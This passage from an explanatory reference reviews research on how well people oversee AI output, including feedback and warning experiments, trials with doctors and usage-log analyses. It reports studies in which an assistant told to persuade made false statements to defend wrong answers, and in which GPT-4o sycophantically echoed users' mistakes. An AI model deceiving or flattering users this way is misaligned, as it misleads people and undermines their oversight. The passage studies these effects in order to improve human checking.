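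Critics mostly accept the pattern but question this explanation. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did on a 20-question test, and everyone guesses 13. A person who scored 8 will overestimate by five points and a person who scored 16 will underestimate by three, although both know equally little. Luck adds to the pattern, because an unlucky test-taker gets a lower score without necessarily lowering their estimate. The limits of the scale can contribute too, since someone who scored 98 out of 100 can overestimate by only two points.

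*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) reproduced the pattern using little more than such limits. It modelled how 665 economics students in Moscow predicted their exam grades, assuming that weak and strong students made equally large random errors. On average these students were quite realistic, predicting 38.6 points out of 100 and getting 39.8. They made their predictions halfway through the exam, could earn a bonus point for predicting within three points of their grade, and had already done the same exercise two months earlier.

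Researchers also disagree about the evidence against the Dunning-Kruger effect. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people at every level of intelligence misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this result probably came from how they recoded participants' answers, and so does not show that the effect is merely a statistical artifact.

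Two larger studies tried to separate the explanations and reached different conclusions. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original tests with about 4,000 people each. Their data best fitted a model in which low scorers were worse at judging whether each of their answers was correct. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested 151 people on visual puzzles. They measured skill on one set of puzzles and self-assessment on another, so that luck on one set could not distort both. They concluded that the pattern came from low scores rather than poor insight.

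McIntosh and colleagues also found that weaker participants' confidence was less informative about which answers were right. They attribute this to weaker participants having less information to judge by, rather than using it less well. Under either explanation, a reviewer who knows little about a subject will have trouble picking out the wrong answers, so the disagreement matters less for oversight than it might seem. Weaker participants were also less confident overall, which casts doubt on the stereotype that the most ignorant people are the most certain.

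### What happened to the effect with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues found no Dunning–Kruger effect among ChatGPT users, using a model that separates general optimism from a lack of information about one's own skill:

estimated share correct = Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

Here θ is a person's skill, *b* is optimism and σ is noise in self-assessment. Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a proportion, and Φ(θ) is the share of problems the person is expected to get right. If σ is 1, people's estimates differ from their true scores only because of optimism. If σ is larger, their estimates move towards the middle of the scale, which makes low scorers overestimate and can make high scorers underestimate. The researchers counted the effect as present only if *b* was above 0 and σ was above 1.

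The table applies their typical values from the first study to two imaginary people.

| Group | *b* | σ | Estimate by someone who scores 6 | Estimate by someone who scores 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm group without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| ChatGPT users | 0.45 | 1.01 | 9.4 | 18.0 |

The strong participant is slightly too modest without AI, but both participants are too optimistic with ChatGPT. The difference in σ was similar in the second study, at 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without it.

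Weak and strong ChatGPT users still misjudged their scores by different amounts. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. ChatGPT had also made people's scores more alike, with many at around 14, which left less difference in performance to notice. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made participants equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing. Aalto University's release goes further and describes a "reversal" of the effect, but this refers to the small correlation with self-rated AI literacy.

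People who overestimate themselves can also reject good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), low-scoring participants tended to overestimate their performance and relied on an AI system less than high scorers did, which contributed to their low scores. Such reviewers might flag many correct outputs because they trust their own wrong answers.

### Where people expect a model to succeed next

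Users also have to decide which tasks to give an AI tool. A clerk who has seen a chatbot summarise claim files well may start asking it whether a policy covers a claim. How safe that is depends on how well success at summarising predicts success at interpreting policies.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, seem to have been the first to measure how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They call the rule that people follow the human generalisation function. In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from moral philosophy to arithmetic.

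For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would. Its average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People may therefore learn more from a failure than from a success, but only if they notice the failure.

A more capable model can do worse in practice if people misjudge where its abilities end. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and nothing else. A user who recognises this will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If the user sees some good answers, assumes that the model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, one answer in three will be wrong.

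To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers used BERT to predict what people would believe and compared the predictions with the answers of eight models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people are predicted to expect right answers and doubt wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, at 0.569. When each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might if a mistake could injure someone, GPT-4 had the lowest score, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the highest, at 0.392.

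The difference between those last two scores is tiny, and it comes from predicted beliefs rather than from tasks people assigned. The scores are more informative about what all eight models had in common. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score is nearly equal to people's average doubt about those answers. A score of about 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means people would have given the models roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong.

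Some of the failures were hard to foresee. Llama-2 correctly identified a footballer's position after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also got an economics calculation right but failed at basic arithmetic. Current models rarely make such simple mistakes, so these examples are little help in predicting which tasks users would misjudge today. A better model's failures could still be just as hard to foresee, because users have more successes to generalise from and the remaining errors may occur on tasks that look safe.

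Newer work suggests that trust can spread further than the survey by Vafa and colleagues implied. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), when people's belief in an AI system was 10 points higher after one task, their expectations for the next were 3 to 4 points higher, even if the tasks were unrelated. The paper attributes this to people forming one overall impression of the system instead of judging each ability separately. People may form such an impression more easily of a single assistant than of the survey's unnamed models. A chatbot that writes good emails could therefore gain some unearned trust on tax law.

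Practice may not correct these expectations. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted an AI system's economic choices. They tended to assume that it would choose as people do, and in particular as they would themselves. The researchers found no evidence that participants with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately. Predicting choices is different from predicting factual errors, but both require the user to know how the tool differs from a person.

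## Experiments that add feedback, training or warnings

Self-taught users have rarely received feedback on which of their judgments were right. Researchers can test how much this matters by giving some people feedback, training or a warning. In the experiments so far, feedback changed how much people trusted an AI tool, but there is much less evidence that it helped them recognise a particular wrong answer.

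### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments whose hypotheses and analysis plans the researchers fixed before looking at the data. In the first, 123 students at an American university answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to argue for a particular answer.

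The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer all four times, twice or never, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, on a question the participant had felt unsure about, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. Its answer was correct for about half of the participants.

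On this final question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of its participants, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Only the difference between 95% and 61% was statistically significant. In the second experiment, another 128 students went through the same procedure but never learned the correct answers. The three assistants then persuaded similar shares of participants, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

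The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed. The third removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder, because the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. The figures in the paper's abstract (67% against 21% with feedback, and 38% against 48% without) come only from the participants in this experiment who had conversations. The others saw a one-line hint.

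The table shows how often participants adopted the AI assistant's answer to the final question. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (conversations) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third (conversations) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
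| Fourth | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People without feedback did not treat the two assistants differently. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it does not show that they prefer a bad assistant.

Participants tended to trust the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and used GPT-5, some participants played the adviser. When the adviser and the person answering disagreed on the first question, the person went with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 50% of the time. Trust in a good assistant therefore had little room to grow, and feedback mainly reduced trust in a poor one. In the first experiment, participants went with the always-wrong assistant in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth. That share rose again on the final question, probably because participants were less sure of their own answers.

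### Learning how far to trust is not learning to spot errors

On the final question of the first experiment, participants resisted false claims no more than true ones, which suggests that feedback had not taught them to recognise bad arguments. The assistants persuaded 82% of participants when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were right 51% of the time before the final conversation and 47% afterwards. In signal detection terms, feedback changed how suspicious participants were at the start of the conversation, but there was no sign that it improved their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

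Accurate feedback can make people more likely to accept an assistant's rare errors. In the third experiment, 67% of the people who had seen confirmation that their assistant was right four times out of four then gave up a correct answer because of its advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same assistant but no feedback. Jones and colleagues do not test this comparison, but the gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A clerk whose supervisor confirms one good summary after another could become less careful in the same way.

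Four rounds may be too few to learn what a bad argument looks like. Two of the three assistants also gave participants no chance to compare good and bad arguments, because each argued only for right answers or only for wrong ones during those rounds. After using the half-right assistant, which gave both kinds, participants accepted 71% of false arguments on the final question and about 87% of true ones, the latter calculated from the published rates. With only 44 people in the group, this difference could be luck, but it would also be expected if people learn from seeing both kinds.

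Participants' prior knowledge made a clearer difference. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI assistants arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point with someone who was 50% confident, but about 17 points with someone who was 90% confident. Almost all of the larger advantage came from people who were confident in the right answer and therefore hard to talk out of it. But participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion in those subjects.

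Some participants who received no feedback noticed that something was wrong. In the second experiment's introductory conversations, participants sided with the always-wrong assistant in 53% of disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%. They also said afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes. Yet on the final question they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Likewise, a clerk might correct a wrong date in one summary without reading the next one any more carefully.

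### Why people without feedback had so little to go on

The design of these experiments made the assistant unusually hard to judge. The researchers told it to persuade people and allowed it to make false statements, which it did in 94% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. Most chatbot errors are accidents, so a person who questions one may get a correction instead of a determined defence. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants overall, while one-line hints persuaded 17%. The findings therefore apply better to a chatbot that argues back than to a summary that the clerk only reads.

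Participants also could not judge the assistant by how often it agreed with them, because they had answered only half of the introductory questions correctly. The researchers chose the four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong. In every group, the assistant agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two.

Jones and colleagues' participants lacked this clue, which may explain why they learned less than Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, who were usually right and could learn something about their advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues also paid nothing for correct answers and observed only five short conversations, so they cannot rule out slower learning over months of use.

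### When people see the results and still misjudge the tool

Feedback on predictions can be harder to use than feedback on facts. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people online to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first gave a probability for each couple on their own, then revised it after seeing an AI system's prediction. Some also saw which information had most influenced the prediction, and some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

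The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. Moving to 50% gives a weight of 0.5, and moving to 60% gives a weight of 1. Moving past the AI's estimate to 70% gives 1.5, and moving away from it to 30% gives −0.5.

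Learning the outcomes increased people's reliance on the AI more, and more consistently, than seeing explanations did. Neither improved their predictions much. Feedback led people both to adjust their guesses past the AI's advice and to move them away from it. When people followed the AI on one couple and then learned that their own first guess had been closer, they trusted it much less on later couples and often went against it. The researchers had chosen a task at which the AI was better than people, so this reaction tended to make people's predictions less accurate.

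A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of wanting to meet again and they don't, the estimate may still have been right, since three in ten such couples should turn out that way. Participants who penalized the AI for one bad result probably gave that result too much weight. The clerk is in a better position to judge the AI's output, because a single missing policy exclusion is clear evidence of an error in the summary.

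Feedback can also produce no visible reaction. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was correct, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change.

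Some of this may be reasonable. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier results. Under the standard formula the researchers used as a benchmark, a correct answer should raise the estimate to 8/11, or about 73%, and a wrong answer should lower it to 7/11, or about 64%. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would report 70% after the correct answer and 60% after the wrong one. The data cannot separate such rounding from a real failure to learn.

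Rounding is a less convincing explanation for people whose estimates never changed in any of the 30 trials. They started and finished about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy. Those who changed their estimate at least once started about as far off but finished 21 points away. Self-rated AI literacy did not predict whose estimates would stay the same. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to revise an estimate when the result was further from what they expected. An employer who wants feedback to change people's estimates might therefore do better to show a running total ("9 of your last 60 approved summaries were wrong") than one result at a time, although the experiment did not test this.

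### Doctors who had taken a course

The participants in these experiments had no special preparation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan whose participants knew both the subject and the tool. They were 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources.

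Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The others received recommendations without these errors. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for the doctors' single preferred diagnosis.

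These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which the recommendations were sound. If the errors hurt performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases would be about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to use the tool, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that doctors remained vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction, but it does not show how much the instruction had protected them. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), every doctor took the training before the experiment began, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points as well, or they might have lost 30.

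The same limit applies to a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all participants had also been trained. Doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on average the doctors made its answers worse, despite their medical knowledge and training. However, they were using the model as an adviser, and doctors whose only job was to check its answers might have changed fewer of the good ones.

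### Warnings that point to a particular case

A warning can be general, like the highlighted note warning Virk and Liu's participants that the AI often made mistakes, or it can concern the specific output in front of the user. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested the two together with 72 doctors who had all had AI training. The study again used six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1.

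Qazi and colleagues compared two groups. One saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown as a red, amber or green traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could therefore be large or barely noticeable. The trial also tested the two kinds of information only together, but the traffic light seems more likely to have produced the benefit because, unlike the benchmark figure, it identified particular recommendations to doubt.

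The traffic light is in effect a second reviewer, because three other models had already been used to check for the error and the doctor had to decide whether to trust the result. The difference between the two groups of doctors therefore does not show how much the doctors contributed. A clinic could find out by comparing them with a simpler arrangement that automatically withholds every red-lit recommendation. A higher score with the lights on also does not mean that the doctors would catch more errors with the lights off.

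Its usefulness also depends on how often the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so there was no particular reason for the three checking models to make them too. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on similar text may make it too and give it a green light. The trial's result may therefore be somewhat better than a hospital would get with natural errors.

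### Teaching people where a model fails

A course can also teach the specific kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, which would give users some of the knowledge of the tool that practice alone may not. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for an error pattern worth teaching.

The first is coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The second is the error ratio, the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a chatbot summarises 1,000 claim files and gets 100 wrong. Of the 120 files with handwritten notes, it gets 40 wrong and 80 right. The pattern "files with handwritten notes" then has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 0.5, so one in three of these summaries is wrong. A clerk who learned this and fully checked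 only those files, 12% of the total, could find 40% of the errors, compared with about 12% if the clerk checked the same number of files at random.

To be useful, a pattern has to cover many of the errors and few of the good summaries. "Difficult files" might cover most of the errors but also so many good summaries that the clerk would have too much to check. A pattern that occurs only twice a year is hardly worth remembering, even if the summaries that fit it are nearly always wrong.

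In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people patterns in GPT-3.5's errors and found that this did not improve their AI-assisted answers to exam questions. To find out why, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether the model's errors formed patterns, and found that they did. On health questions, for example, two subject areas with an error ratio of at least 0.5 accounted for 36.7% of the errors.

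A more likely cause was the automatic method that produced the descriptions. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well different methods recovered known failure patterns. The 2023 method never averaged above 3.25, while giving a language model the list of errors and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4. People in the earlier experiment may have learned descriptions that were partly wrong.

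The 2023 experiment also measured the accuracy of people's final answers, which may not reflect what they learned. Someone may correctly decide not to trust the AI on a statistics question and still answer it wrong because they don't know statistics. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the lesson with the same descriptions but instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, once before the lesson and once after.

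Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting where the model would fail. The average improvement was large relative to the differences between people (Cohen's *d* = 0.88). People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the others, which is encouraging for ordinary users.

The result is promising but may not hold up. There was no comparison group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some might have improved by thinking about them again. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with online workers produced many careless or confused responses. After the lesson, accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants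 seem to have applied some of the descriptions to the wrong questions. With 20 questions across 15 categories, most of these figures are based on one or two questions.

Knowing where a model tends to fail helps a user decide, before reading its output, which outputs to check or which tasks to do another way, but it does not reveal which of the handwritten files went wrong. Such patterns may also account for a smaller share of errors as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A lower threshold would include more patterns, but users would have more to remember and would face more false alarms.

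### Short lessons for inexperienced users

Two 2026 experiments involved people who were closer to ordinary users than trained doctors are. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 people with little chatbot experience and an average age of 50. The study examined sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with the user's views even when those views are wrong. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be in an imagined survival situation, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

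When people's first rankings contained more wrong items, so did the model's recommendations. Final rankings were worse when the model repeated a larger share of the person's mistakes. A user who asks a chatbot for its opinion of a draft may therefore get their own errors back, apparently confirmed.

After two rounds, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. The control group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other group learned specific defences, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. In the next two rounds, the model became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as users in the second group had. The odds of this fell to about a quarter of what the control group's results would have predicted. But the model repeated just as many wrong items overall, and neither group's final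 rankings improved detectably.

Some of the fall in copying may have been a return to normal, because the group with the specific training had started with more copying than the control group on a related measure. The lesson did change something about how people used the tool, but it apparently did not teach them enough about wilderness survival to notice which items were wrong, and a few minutes of video could hardly have done so.

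Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a playful tutorial that puts people in the position of a language model in training. Participants predict words, imitate sample answers and choose the response that would earn a higher reward. About half of the 274 people in the study took the tutorial, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. All of them then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards certain hotels.

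The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, although the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The trial is one of the few to compare a lesson with something close to no lesson and to observe what people did instead of asking them how much they had learned. Its weakness as evidence about oversight is that participants had no wrong output to find. A person who refused to give to Save the Children counted as a success for the tutorial, as did one who refused a swindler. Fan and colleagues may have taught people to spot manipulation, or just to be warier of chatbots in general.

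### Comparing instruction, feedback and warnings

General instruction can teach the clerk that summaries leave things out and that a confident tone is not evidence of accuracy. Feedback on the clerk's past judgments can show how often this chatbot leaves things out when it summarizes these files. A warning on a particular summary can direct the clerk to the part that needs checking.

| Remedy | Clearest effect in these experiments | What an employer would need |
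|---|---|---|
| General instruction | Less persuasion by chatbots, less exact copying of users' errors | A course, with updates when the tool changes |
| Practice with feedback | Less reliance on assistants that had been wrong | The correct answer for a sample of outputs, including approved ones |
| Warnings on particular outputs | Better diagnoses by trained doctors | A second check that does not share the tool's mistakes |

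Instruction is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to offer to everyone, but it has the least evidence that it helps people catch errors. None of these trials randomly assigned people to training or no training and then counted the wrong outputs they caught. In the trial with 44 doctors, 20 hours of teaching on top of a medical degree still left a substantial loss, which limits what we can expect from instruction. It probably works best when it changes a routine, for example by getting someone to look up every court case.

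Feedback has the strongest experimental support for correcting misplaced trust. Its effect on error detection is less certain, because no experiment here gave people a long series of good and bad outputs with feedback on each and then tested them on new ones. The modest gains from feedback in face matching suggest that this kind of practice could help where errors leave visible signs. The practice would need to include errors the person missed. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that feedback could do more harm than good if the clerk heard only about good summaries.

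Of the three remedies, only warnings help the clerk choose between two summaries that look equally good. Suppose the clerk has time to open 15 of 100 files, and a warning system marks 7 of the 10 wrong summaries and 8 of the 90 correct ones. The clerk would find seven errors by opening the 15 marked files, compared with one or two by picking 15 at random. The other three errors would go through unmarked, and the clerk would have less reason than before to look at them.

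A warning about a particular output is therefore likely to bring the quickest improvement for a self-taught user who can check that output against a source. A tenant with no source to check would learn from a red light that the chatbot's answer on notice periods is doubtful, but would still have to ask someone who knows. Feedback is still useful alongside warnings. If a supervisor fully checks a random sample of summaries each month, including green-lit ones, the clerk can find out how often the light and the chatbot are each wrong.

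## What usage records, surveys and interviews show about learning by doing

The lessons in these experiments lasted from a few minutes to 20 hours. Many people have used AI tools at work for much longer and may have taught themselves to check the output. Records of real use cover far more people than any experiment, but nobody has established which of the recorded outputs were wrong, so the records can't be used to calculate a hit rate. They can show whether people change how they use a tool as they gain experience. In surveys and interviews, people describe how they learned and how they check the output.

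### Following the same people for six months

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed conversations with Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. To follow people from their first conversation, they excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months. They sampled 11,905 people, from those who used it on a single day to those who used it on 50 days or more. Because heavy users are rare, they included more of them than a random sample would contain.

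People's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length, between the first and last quarters of their active days. The share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by 2% at most over the same period.

Heavy users completed more tasks than occasional users, but they had done so from the beginning. For summary requests, for example, people active on 26 or more days had a completion rate 19 points higher than people active on ten or fewer. Across the measures, differences between heavy and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes within each person over time.

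The overall mix of tasks on Bing Copilot changed more than individual users' habits did. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of tasks to 49% over the six months, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced these trends mainly to new users who arrived with different habits. A similar trend in an employer's totals could therefore come from different people starting to use the tool rather than from staff learning.

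People also used the chatbot for roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. Carroll and Rosson saw something similar among early computer users, who stopped exploring once they had a good enough method. Hicke and Tomlinson cite research on another set of conversations, in which people settled into their ways of wording requests within the first three to five conversations.

The measure of task completion is crude. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each conversation by whether the user's main task was complete. When two people labeled a sample of the conversations, they agreed with each other on 62%. One agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. The sample had an unusual mix of labels, and the researchers estimate that agreement with the model across all conversations would be 72% and 81%. In a second collection, many conversations that the model labeled incomplete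 had no real task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi".

Random labeling mistakes make a real improvement look smaller than it is. But the same labels showed clear differences between heavy and occasional users, so they would probably have shown a large improvement within individuals too. The averages could still hide that some people improved while others got worse. Six months with a 2024 chatbot may also be too short to judge how people learn over several years.

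### Why long-standing users do better

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, was more optimistic about experience. In a sample of conversations from one week in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than everyone else.

| What the comparison held constant | Advantage of longer-standing users |
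|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 percentage points |
| The specific task | About 3 points |
| The task, AI model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The second row matters because people who had used Claude for longer brought it different tasks. They used it more for work, for instance, and might have chosen tasks it was more likely to succeed at. Some of their advantage remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a company.

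Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned by doing, but it also points out two other explanations. Early adopters of Claude may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it, so they no longer appear in the data.

Longer-standing users can have a higher average success rate than new ones simply because weaker users are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, so the average is 70%. After six months, 40 of the stronger users remain but only 20 of the weaker ones. If nobody has improved and everyone who remains has the same number of conversations, their average is now 73.3%, about three points higher than that of new users.

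This kind of selection could explain why the two analyses differ. Hicke and Tomlinson compared people with their own earlier selves, which removes stable differences such as occupation or education. Anthropic compared different people during the same week. Holding the task constant does not remove these differences, because a professional analyst and a student may both ask Claude to value a company.

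The Bing Copilot analysis is better designed to show whether individuals improve. But it used older data and a different chatbot, and Claude's users may have learned more than Bing Copilot's did. Anthropic could separate learning from selection by following new users from the day they sign up and keeping track of those who leave.

### What counts as a successful conversation

Even if Claude's users did learn something, they may not have learned to catch errors. Claude itself labeled each conversation as successful or not, much as GPT-4o-mini labeled whether Bing Copilot's users had completed their tasks. In Hicke and Tomlinson's example, a user who asks for a description of photosynthesis has completed the task once the chatbot provides one. If the description contained a plausible mistake that neither the user nor the labeling model detected, the task would probably still count as complete.

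The insurance clerk's conversations would have the same problem. If the chatbot leaves out a policy exclusion and the clerk thanks it and approves the summary, a model that reads only the conversation would have no evidence of the failure. If the clerk instead notices the missing exclusion, argues with the chatbot and writes the summary by hand, the model may well label the conversation unsuccessful, even though the clerk's oversight was better.

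Experienced users may succeed more often because they write better prompts, which would still be useful. Suppose the clerk learns to give clearer instructions, and the number of wrong summaries falls from 10 in 100 to 7. If the clerk still catches 60% of wrong summaries and rejects 10% of correct ones, the error rate among approved summaries falls from 4.7% to about 3.2%, even though the clerk is no better at recognising a wrong summary.

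### Subject knowledge in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined how success depends on what people know. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert.

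Expertise here is close to what this reference calls subject knowledge. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules an accounting script had to follow and noticing a case it handled wrongly.

Anthropic called a success "verified" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the session also contained firm evidence of this, such as software that passed its tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions where something had gone wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

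A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Many of the successful users were not programmers, which fits the prediction that knowing the subject helps more than knowing the tool.

However, part of the link between expertise and success comes from how Anthropic measured them. Claude rated both from the same conversation, counting what the user asked it to verify as a sign of expertise and a passing test as a sign of success. A user who asked for tests could therefore raise both ratings. Experts may also have given clearer instructions, so the results do not show how many mistakes they caught.

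### Checks that appear in the chat

Another Anthropic project, the *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), came closer to measuring how people check AI outputs. It covered 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges between the user and Claude. A version of Claude recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviors that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use.

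In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, an interactive tool or a piece of code. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced a document, code or similar |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
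| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

When people wanted a finished product, they gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to question the result in the chat. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no further checking.

Anthropic also mentions a more innocent explanation, that people may check documents and code somewhere else. A programmer can run the code, and a manager can send a draft to a colleague. The clerk's best check is to compare the summary with the claim file, which would leave no trace in the conversation. The 3.7-point difference means that about 37 fewer conversations in every 1,000 contained a visible fact check, but the total number of checks could be lower, the same or higher.

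The tasks also differed. Someone asking about a medicine may have many more facts to check than someone designing a web page. A user who asks Claude to explain its reasoning hasn't necessarily caught an error, because the answer may be correct or the user may accept a bad explanation.

Anthropic found that users who built on earlier answers, instead of accepting the first one, were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, so it recommends continuing the conversation. But a user who doubts an answer will usually send another message, so the doubt may cause the longer conversation. A longer conversation also gives people more opportunities to question something.

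The index covers a single week, so it cannot show whether the same people check more as they gain experience. Anthropic plans to compare new and experienced users in later work.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

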